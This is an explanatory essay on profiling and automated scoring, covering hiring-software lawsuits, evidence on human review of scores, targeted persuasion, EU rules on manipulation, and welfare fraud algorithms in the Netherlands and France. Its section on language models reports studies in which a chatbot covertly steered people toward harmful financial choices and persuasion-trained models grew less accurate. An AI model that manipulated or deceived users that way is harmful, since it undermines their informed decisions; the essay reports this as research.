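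Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, in California in January 2026, relying instead on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They argue that Eightfold's ratings are consumer reports, like those of a credit bureau, because the company collects information about applicants and rates their likely success in a job from 0 to 5. If so, Eightfold should have given applicants notice, access and a chance to correct mistakes. Eightfold answered that it uses data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. In October 2024, the federal consumer finance regulator issued guidance that took a view close to the job seekers', but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025.

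A plaintiff like Mobley has to show that software treated a protected group worse, which usually requires data only the company has. The plaintiffs in the Eightfold case only need to show that the law covers the ratings. Winning that case would give applicants less, however, because a person could correct a wrong job title and still receive a rating of 1 from a formula that predicts job performance badly.

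### Do reviewers correct scores or defer to them?

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how recommendations from a simulated AI system affected 528 people's choices between job candidates. Without the AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. The participants were not recruiters with a job to fill, but the result is troubling because biased recommendations swayed people who otherwise chose fairly.

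Experts also defer to automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Reading X-rays differs from judging loan applications, but the radiologists could see the image themselves and had years of training in how to read it, advantages that someone reviewing a loan score may lack.

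Other experiments found less deference. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch mistakes, since people may also follow bad advice from an expert.

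The most encouraging evidence comes from the child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault made it show staff the wrong risk score for some families that callers had reported. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They did not know about the fault, but they could read the records and knew what the caller had said, so they had independent grounds to doubt the score.

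Reviewers can also do harm by overruling an accurate score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule a risk tool. When they did, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool would have, and the other 10 percent did better. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar pattern among managers who received job test results. Hires left sooner under managers who overrode the test more often.

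*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to lose accuracy when the AI was better. The review covers many tasks besides judging people, but it suggests that a lender should not expect a human reviewer to improve an accurate score just by looking at it again.

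### Oversight that protects the system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they cannot do. He argues that such policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a questionable algorithm, promise that staff will check it, and then blame the staff when it goes wrong, rather than the company that built it or the managers who chose it.

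Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that its staff can oversee it, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. He would still keep people involved in decisions. These requirements would have caught a system whose reviewers never disagree with it. Gathering the evidence would be expensive for a small council that wants to sort parking appeals, so the amount required should probably depend on what people could lose. The Allegheny study suggests that oversight can work, because staff there did what Green doubts most reviewers can do.

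European regulators partly share his concern. In their joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, they warn organisations against inventing human involvement to escape Article 22. For oversight to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. After leaving the EU, Britain relaxed its general restriction on automated decisions in a 2025 law but kept a similar test. Under that law, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

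The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied such a test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had blocked several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the evidence. The court found that human involvement in these decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had, and the drivers had no chance to discuss the accusations with them.

Under the AI Act, companies must also design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override them and stay aware that they may trust the systems too much. Many credit and hiring scores count as high-risk. But Barczentewicz notes that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties for most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

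A reviewer's authority and competence are easier to check on paper than their influence on decisions. A regulator might count how often reviewers overrule the score, but a reviewer who changes only 1 percent of decisions may not be paying attention, or the score may be very good. A better test would be to slip some deliberately wrong scores into the reviewer's work, as airport security services test their staff with fake weapons. If the reviewer overrules wrong scores no more often than right ones, the review is not correcting the score's errors.

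### What a human adds

If a credit score reflects everything anyone knows about an applicant's risk, a human reviewer cannot make it more accurate. If she reverses refusals, those loans will default about as often as the score predicts. She can still act on objections that apply even to an accurate score, for example by offering a smaller loan or asking the bank to remove postal codes from the scorecard. These are decisions about what the bank should do, which a forecast doesn't settle. Review gives the applicant some say only if the reviewer has the power to make these decisions, not just to report the score.

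When a score is wrong about an applicant, a reviewer's value depends mostly on whether she knows something the score left out. In the lowest band of Experian's chart, three people repay for every two who default. Suppose a bank earns €500 on each repaid loan, loses €2,000 on each default, and refuses 1,000 people in that band. It would break even only if at least 80 percent of the people it accepted repaid. The table compares two reviewers who each reverse 100 refusals.

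| | Would repay | Would default | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who sees only the file and chooses no better than chance | 60 | 40 | −€50,000 |
| Reviewer who hears from applicants and is right nine times in ten | 90 | 10 | +€25,000 |

The figures for money and for the second reviewer's accuracy are invented, but the comparison explains much of the evidence. People who recheck the facts behind a good score tend to add errors, while people with further information, like the staff in Allegheny County, can remove some. Letting the applicant reply therefore helps accuracy as well as dignity, because she may be the only one who knows that the debt was her brother's or that she starts a new job on Monday. She also has a reason to exaggerate, so the bank will want proof.

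An individual's reply works less well against a fault in the formula itself. When an American health program used patients' costs as a measure of their medical needs, someone reviewing one patient's file would have seen a low predicted cost that was probably correct. Researchers found the error only by comparing many equally ill patients. A refused loan applicant cannot make that comparison either, even with a perfect explanation. Regulators, auditors or courts with access to the whole system can, and so can the lender, if it records why its reviewers reverse decisions. But those records would leave out people who did not appeal, including those who trusted the score too much to question it.

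## Whether profiles make people easier to manipulate

When a bank refuses a borrower, she knows that it has made a decision about her, and she can ask for the reasons. But an organisation can also use a profile to influence decisions that people make themselves, such as what to buy or how to vote. Nobody tells them about it, and they may never suspect there is anything to contest. The EU's 2019 guidelines object to both scoring and manipulating people, and the two are closely connected if a profile shows what will influence a particular person.

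### Persuasion, nudging and hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion offers people reasons they can weigh for themselves. Coercion leaves them only one reasonable option, but they know what is happening. Deception counts as manipulation because it plants a false belief, though a manipulator can also play on guilt or fear without lying.

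On this definition, the same words can be harmless or manipulative. A psychiatrist who advertises on a health website is informing people who came looking for help. If software instead showed the same advert to people it classifies as likely to be depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst, Susser and colleagues would condemn this as manipulative.

Nudges are harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein use the word for any way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any of them or significantly changing the incentives. A nutrition label is a nudge that helps people think. Susser and colleagues say that putting salad at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it works best on people who don't notice it, but that it may still be justified.

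Most nudges are the same for everyone. A speed hump slows ambulances as well as speeding drivers. Google Maps, by contrast, suggests a route, tracks where the driver goes and suggests another. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) coined the term for nudges that software continually adjusts to one person, using data about that person and about everyone else. Few drivers mind, because the app is designed to give them the quick journey they want. A gambling site could use the same method to keep trying different offers until a customer who meant to stop places another bet.

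Yeung calls such techniques extraordinarily powerful, a claim that experiments can test. In one of her examples, Facebook changed the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread. When users saw fewer cheerful posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. Facebook did not tailor the changes to each user's weaknesses, so the experiment is only a weak test of her claim.

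### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known test of personality targeting is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues. They ran three real advertising campaigns on Facebook. Advertisers could select users by interest but not by personality, so the researchers relied on earlier data showing which interests extraverts and introverts tend to have. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, the advert for extraverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and one for introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout".

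| Product | Trait | People reached | Purchases or installations | Increase with a matching advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Extraversion | 3,129,993 | 390 | 54% |
| Crossword app | Openness to experience | 84,176 | 500 | 31% |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,250 | 1,837 | About 20% |

The increase is relative to an advert written for the opposite personality in the first two campaigns, and to the game's usual advert in the third. The beauty retailer's 54 percent increase was on a small base, since only about one person in 8,000 bought anything. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, matching added roughly 80 purchases among 1.6 million people. That may be worthwhile for a retailer, but it is far from mind control.

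Even this small effect is uncertain. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook does not show adverts to a random part of the chosen audience. Its software selects the people most likely to respond to each advert, so the extraverts who saw the extraverted advert may have differed from those who saw the other one. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their reply is partly convincing, because software that found good customers would have helped both adverts. But the software chooses the audience for each advert separately, so the objection can't be dismissed without a randomised test.

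### Debates with a language model

Experiments with language models usually avoid this problem because the researchers control who sees what. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

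GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had these details. Participants who debated the informed model had 81 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than those who debated a person without the details. In other words, when the model and the person were not equally persuasive, the model was more persuasive 64 percent of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 did not clearly beat human opponents, and human opponents did not clearly benefit from having them.

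The 81 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems that a very thin profile is enough, because it combines the effect of the details with the effect of arguing against GPT-4 at all. It is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 26 to 161 percent.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, found that personalization had a far smaller effect. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased its persuasive effect by only about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, and changing its instructions by as much as 27 percent. The most effective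 instructions were to give plenty of facts and evidence.

Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had already reported a similar result in 2024. In their study of 8,587 people, GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but those tailored to the reader's characteristics were not detectably more persuasive than the untailored ones.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Matz and her colleagues mostly compared a matching advert with a mismatched one. The mismatched advert could put people off, which would make the matching one look more effective than it is. Salvi and his colleagues used human opponents as their baseline. Hackenburg and his colleagues compared models that had personal information with the same models without it, which is the most direct test of what the information adds. Their sample was also more than 80 times the size of Salvi's,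 so chance is much less likely to explain their result.

A model without a profile of someone still learns about them as they talk. Someone who writes that she opposes a tax because her shop barely makes a profit gives the model a better starting point than her age or party would. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to describe their evidence, and GPT-4 then replied to it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Demographic details may therefore add little in a conversation, but they could matter more in an advert, where there is only one attempt.

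These studies measured how much people changed their views, not whether they were manipulated as Susser and colleagues define it. An honest argument can change someone's views more than a trick can. Costello's participants knew they were reading counterarguments and could check them. In the British study, however, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Someone who changes her mind because of an invented statistic has been deceived, whether or not the model had a profile of her. Training a model to persuade therefore looks like a bigger danger than giving it a profile, at least in political conversations.

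### Choosing whom to target

Finding people who are already vulnerable may be the most worrying use of a profile, but the experiments on tailored messages leave it out. Suppose that 2 percent of people are desperate for money, and that an advert for a very expensive loan persuades 20 percent of them but only 0.1 percent of everyone else. A lender that shows the advert to 1,000 people at random will reach about 20 desperate people and get about five customers. If a profile lets the lender choose 1,000 people of whom half are desperate, the same advert will get about 100 customers.

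The figures are invented, but they show why a small average effect of tailoring isn't very reassuring. The lender gets 20 times as many customers without changing the advert's wording. An experiment that compared tailored and standard wording in a random sample would not detect this increase. To test this directly, researchers would have to find desperate people and offer them bad loans, which no ethics committee should allow.

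Companies may already be able to find vulnerable people. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 Australian newspaper report on internal Facebook documents that described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or a "failure". Facebook said it had never used this to target adverts. Guesses about personality are fairly rough, but a lender doesn't need them if it can see that someone has recently searched about eviction.

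Manipulation also works without a profile. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered 1,963 Americans a doubtful identity protection plan. When the screen let people accept or decline easily, 11 percent accepted. The share rose to 26 percent when the screen made declining slightly harder, and to 42 percent when people faced an aggressive series of obstacles. People with less education were more likely to give in to the milder version, so a trick that is the same for everyone can still affect some groups more than others.

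In a smaller experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people make financial and emotional decisions with the help of a chatbot. In the financial decisions, 62 percent moved towards a harmful option when the chatbot was secretly trying to steer them there, compared with 36 percent when it was neutral. This is much closer to manipulation than the debates were. It shows that a hidden aim can be dangerous, but it does not show how much a profile would add to the danger.

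### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The first, in Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not intend any of this, and the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data.

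Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The influence must materially distort behaviour and meet the same requirement of significant harm, but it doesn't have to be hidden. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's guidance gives examples of what the first ban does and does not cover. A wellbeing chatbot would break the ban if it exploited people's weaknesses to push them into exercising without rest or water, and if some of them could be expected to follow the advice and become seriously ill. A chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking would not break it, even if quitting caused them some stress. Nor would a music service that detected listeners' moods and chose songs to match,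 as long as it did not lead them into depression or harm them in some other way.

One of the Commission's examples of what the second ban covers is using an algorithm to advertise predatory financial products to people in poor postal districts who desperately need money. But a bank may lawfully consider a customer's age or finances in its lending decisions, for instance to protect people from taking on too much debt. Under the guidance, loneliness is not a specific social situation because anyone can be lonely, but the first ban may still protect a lonely person from manipulative techniques.

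### Rules on deceptive design

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has a lower threshold because it doesn't require significant harm. Its Article 25 forbids platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue tick suggested that X had verified who a user was, when anyone could pay for the tick.

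However, Article 25 covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under the GDPR or the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The directive already prohibits many deceptive designs, but regulators often have to prove that each one is unfair.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a bill published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would extend a ban much like Article 25 to every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the bill's blacklist of ten designs that would always be illegal, including fake notifications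 and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add new digital tricks to the list without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, think the Commission should be able to update the rules on offline tricks in the same way.

The bill does less about profiles. Traders could not target adverts by profiling people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, or by using sensitive data such as health data. They also could not use profiling to set prices in a way likely to harm someone they know to be a minor or vulnerable. The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the bill omits it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. An advert aimed at people who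 have just lost their jobs could therefore escape the targeting rules, although the general ban on unfair practices might still catch it. In the German commentary *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), Dachwitz (2026) complains that consumers would remain unprotected against online tracking and the trade in their data.

The bill also changes who counts as vulnerable. Besides age and disability, it mentions any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. But the gravity requirement could exclude many of the people Domínguez de Olazábal has in mind, who are exhausted, lonely or short of money on a particular evening. Software that continually adjusts to its user is most useful for finding such moments.

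Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to stay off unless users switched them on. The default matters a great deal if people tend to leave settings unchanged, which is the kind of habit nudges rely on.

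Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the bill. It would apply 12 months after it came into force.

### Whether the law should wait for harm

The smoking chatbot example shows what critics dislike about the AI Act's approach. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms the way a person decides, even if the decision turns out well. Someone who suddenly lost a lifelong habit without knowing why might be glad but also disturbed, because the change would not feel like their own. On this view, judging the chatbot only by its effect on the smoker's health overlooks the harm to how they decide. Susser and colleagues think manipulation always needs a justification but is not always wrong, since it might be the only way to save a life.

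The usual reply is that regulators can't observe people's thoughts, so they may find no evidence of lost autonomy as they would of lost savings or hospital admissions. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, add that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that online technology reduces autonomy has to test this. Companies facing fines of up to 7 percent of turnover can also reasonably ask for a rule they can apply in advance.

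The law needs an observable test, but harm isn't the only candidate and may not be the easiest to prove. A regulator who relies on harm must show that the technique caused it, which means showing what people would otherwise have done. Harm can also be spread across so many people that nobody loses much. A company that tricks ten million people out of €5 each makes €50 million. The AI Act mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might try to add these losses together, but it isn't clear that many small losses count as significant harm.

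Testing a design avoids much of this difficulty. An inspector can check whether an offer really ends when its countdown clock runs out. A regulator can repeat Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment with a company's own screens and count how many more people accept than when the choice is presented neutrally. It seems sensible to keep requiring significant harm for the AI Act's heaviest fines and to use these easier tests in ordinary consumer law, which is roughly where the EU is heading.

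They work less well when the manipulation lies in the choice of audience. The psychiatrist's advert would look ordinary on anyone's screen. An inspector would need the targeting instructions and the data behind them to find out that the software was showing it to depressed people at their worst hours.

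## What happened when governments scored welfare claimants

Welfare offices spied on claimants long before they had algorithms. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a Dutch mother of three, learned that a neighbour who worked for the local social services had been secretly recording visits from a male friend. The office cut her benefits because the friend might have been giving her money, and she won only by going to court. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant's home, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

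Officials hoped risk scores would let them catch more fraud and error while leaving most honest people alone. Judges, journalists and campaigners have since revealed much about how such scores worked in the Netherlands and France.

### SyRI's secret risk model

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, let Dutch public bodies combine their files to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It grew out of earlier file matching, such as a project launched in 2005 in which officials used water consumption figures to check the actual living situations of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports that pilots ran for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis before parliament provided one, with no meaningful debate. Several legislators had trouble remembering their part in it when a newspaper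 later asked them.

Much of what the public knows about SyRI comes from the judgment that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The law allowed the system to use 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, debts, housing, education and whether someone had to take a civic integration course. A foundation replaced people's names with codes and ran the combined files through a risk model, which gave points for each risk indicator. People whose total fell below a fixed cut-off faced no further action. The foundation restored the names of the rest, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided whom to report as worth investigating.

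Less probable indicators earned more points. This is an odd way to build a score, because a circumstance that is rare in the general population may be just as rare among fraudsters. One of the government's examples was a person with several lock-up garages who registers several vehicles in a short time. Few people do this, but some of them may do it because they like old cars. The government said that experience had confirmed its indicators, but it gave the court no verifiable evidence.

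A risk report could stay on file for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. Nobody had to tell the person it concerned. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

Several civil society groups and two writers sued, and a trade union federation joined them. The judges agreed with the government that fraud was a serious problem, that the state should use new technology against it, and that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked. They did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR, but they held that it significantly affected a person's private life.

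The law failed because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government kept the model, its indicators and the data used in each project secret, so the judges could not verify its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree or see how people would defend themselves against a report. They thought SyRI might link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and nobody outside the government could check whether it did. Analysts reviewed each hit, but this did not solve the problem because the final selection was secret too. Each agency also decided for itself which of its data a project needed, and no independent body assessed the combination beforehand.

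The government defended the secrecy by arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. This is a reasonable worry about some indicators, such as an undeclared bank account, but it does not justify hiding everything. Amsterdam and France later published the criteria they used.

The government did not appeal, so the judgment is final, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. The judges found that the law gave nobody a way to know whether SyRI had discriminated against anyone, but they did not find that it had. The ruling left the government free to try again with better safeguards.

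### The childcare benefits scandal

The greatest harm came from the Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a childcare allowance. Over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center. Many families went into debt and some into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to help choose which parents to investigate. Critics, including the Dutch data protection authority, objected that the model used people's income and whether they were Dutch citizens. But parents could also be selected for investigation in other ways, and the model's exact role remains unclear. In one early case, officials stopped payments to hundreds of families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used.

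The consequences were so severe because of how the authority read the law, not because of the risk score. For years it required parents to repay a whole year's allowance over a small mistake, such as failing to prove that they had paid all of their own share of the costs, and courts long accepted this reading. A family could therefore owe tens of thousands of euros after a check that should have led to a minor correction. With a more accurate model, fewer honest parents would have faced this process, but it would still have ruined some who had only made a mistake.

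The tax authority also kept a list of fraud signals, the Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening (FSV). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the list was used to record and assess signals from the authority's own systems, other public bodies and third parties. More than 270,000 people were on it. The Dutch data protection authority found that the list had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. Without a defined purpose, officials cannot say when a signal is out of date or who should not see it. A person could be put on the FSV because somebody was suspicious, whereas China's court blacklist at least requires that the person has failed to obey a court judgment.

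A lawyer for some of the affected parents, two members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pieced all this together over several years. The parents did not learn it by asking the authority. People on the list have continued to go to court. In one case, the finance ministry wrote to a person on the FSV that they were not entitled to compensation, and the Council of State ruled that this letter was a decision a judge could review. The European Commission now considers that some scoring of this kind can fall under the EU's ban on social scoring.

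### Rotterdam's 315 variables

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains that the newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to obtain it. The city eventually handed over the model and its code but refused to release the training data. It then accidentally disclosed much of that data in the source code of a file of charts.

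The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, mental health history and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 variables concerned language. One had codes for 265 languages, plus a zero that applied to many people and that the city admitted it did not understand. The model passed each person through 500 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and added the results into a score between 0 and 1. The city selected the people with the highest scores for investigation, 1,000 on average.

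Some claimants only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators went into the homes of others, reportedly searching the laundry and counting toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayments and sometimes the loss of all support.

To test the model, the journalists made two copies of the data that differed in only one fact about each person, then compared the scores. The model flagged 1.25 times as many people when everyone was listed as female as when everyone was listed as male. People were more than twice as likely to be flagged if their Dutch language skills were listed as poor rather than good. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data as a whole, but changing only parenthood made people just 1.09 times as likely to be flagged. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend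 to share. The effects also added up, so a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics.

These figures show whom the model flagged, but not whether it was wrong about them, because the journalists did not have the investigation results for each group. If one group broke the rules more often, an accurate model would flag more of its members.

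The evidence that the model was unreliable for young people is better. Age affected the score more than any other variable, and the young scored highest. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The city had also trained the model on past investigations, some of which began with anonymous tips or targeted a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A model trained on such records can learn to give higher scores to the kinds of people the city used to suspect.

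Rotterdam's code included a test for bias against certain groups, but the city confirmed it had not used it. According to Pulitzer Center, outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data might produce biased results. The city changed its choice of variables four times, failed to remove the bias and stopped using the model in 2021. The journalists published their investigation two years later, though some later accounts credit it for the city's decision. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have spotted the problem before it used the model by examining the categories it relied on. They have a point, since one of those categories was a caseworker's opinion of someone's appearance, which is plainly a poor reason to suspect fraud.

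### Amsterdam tries to build a fair one

Amsterdam began work on its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, and tried to avoid these mistakes. The model would screen new welfare applications and pick out those that needed investigation, which caseworkers did at the time. It used only 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postal code, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

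The city consulted its data protection officer, an independent commission and the firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, objected and persuaded the city to use fewer variables. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether, writing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

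The first test used real applications, but the results did not affect applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures, which the city calculated at the journalists' request.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
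| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. The city had chosen the second measure because it wanted every group to carry an equal share of the wrongful investigations.

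It then corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases where a non-Western applicant's file had needed investigation, and more weight to cases where a non-Western applicant's file had not needed it. For Western applicants it did the reverse. This worked in testing, but a pilot with live applications in mid-2023 gave different results.

| | Nationality | Sex |
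|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| First model | Non-Dutch 30% more often; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men 14% more often |
| Corrected model, in testing | About equal | Men still more often |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch more often | Women 22% more often |

The correction also made the gap between parents and other applicants larger. The city hadn't checked for this.

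Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. The pilot ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, a small sample for measuring differences of this size. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants, a gap of 22 percent between women and men would arise by chance about one time in ten. If it wrongly flagged 25 percent, the odds would be about one in 45. This uncertainty is some reason to agree with Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot and wanted another year of testing.

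Smart Check also performed worse in the pilot than expected. It was supposed to start fewer investigations and find more errors per investigation, and internal tests had suggested that it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Instead, it started more investigations and was barely more likely to find an application that needed one. The threshold for flagging an application was probably too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the threshold does not explain the new bias.

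Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city returned to its caseworkers, who by its own measurements were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### France publishes its criteria

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores people on a far larger scale. Its local offices pay 13.8 million households a month, and an algorithm estimates which of them are likely to have been overpaid. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a new version that the offices began using in January 2026.

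The score estimates the chance that a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. It comes from a logistic regression, the same method as in most credit scoring. The version for periods before a recent reform uses 17 variables. The risk rises if a household:

- receives the minimum income benefit or the benefit for low-paid workers
- has a partner who does not work, a child who is a student or children over 19
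- receives or pays child support
- has recently started or stopped self-employment
- receives larger benefit payments

It falls if the household earns more than one and a half times the minimum wage, or if a legal guardian manages its file.

CNAF left gender, address, nationality, past checks and how often people log in to their accounts out of its model. It kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain its link to overpayment. Disability benefits passed this test, but they did not improve the predictions enough to stay in the model. The agency also avoided Rotterdam's problem with past investigations. It trained the model on 12,000 randomly chosen files that it had checked in full, and it does not retrain the model on the results of its own checks.

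In 2024 the previous version led to 166,000 checks. Some were done on paper, and sworn inspectors with special powers did others in person. The offices can normally go back two years and demand repayment. Inspectors classed 7 percent of the cases checked as fraud, which they distinguish from error by intent.

Fifteen organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They argue that it breaks data protection law and discriminates against people who are poor or disabled. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised discriminatory effects. In January 2026, the agency published the code of its new model, after refusing earlier requests for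 the code of the model then in use.

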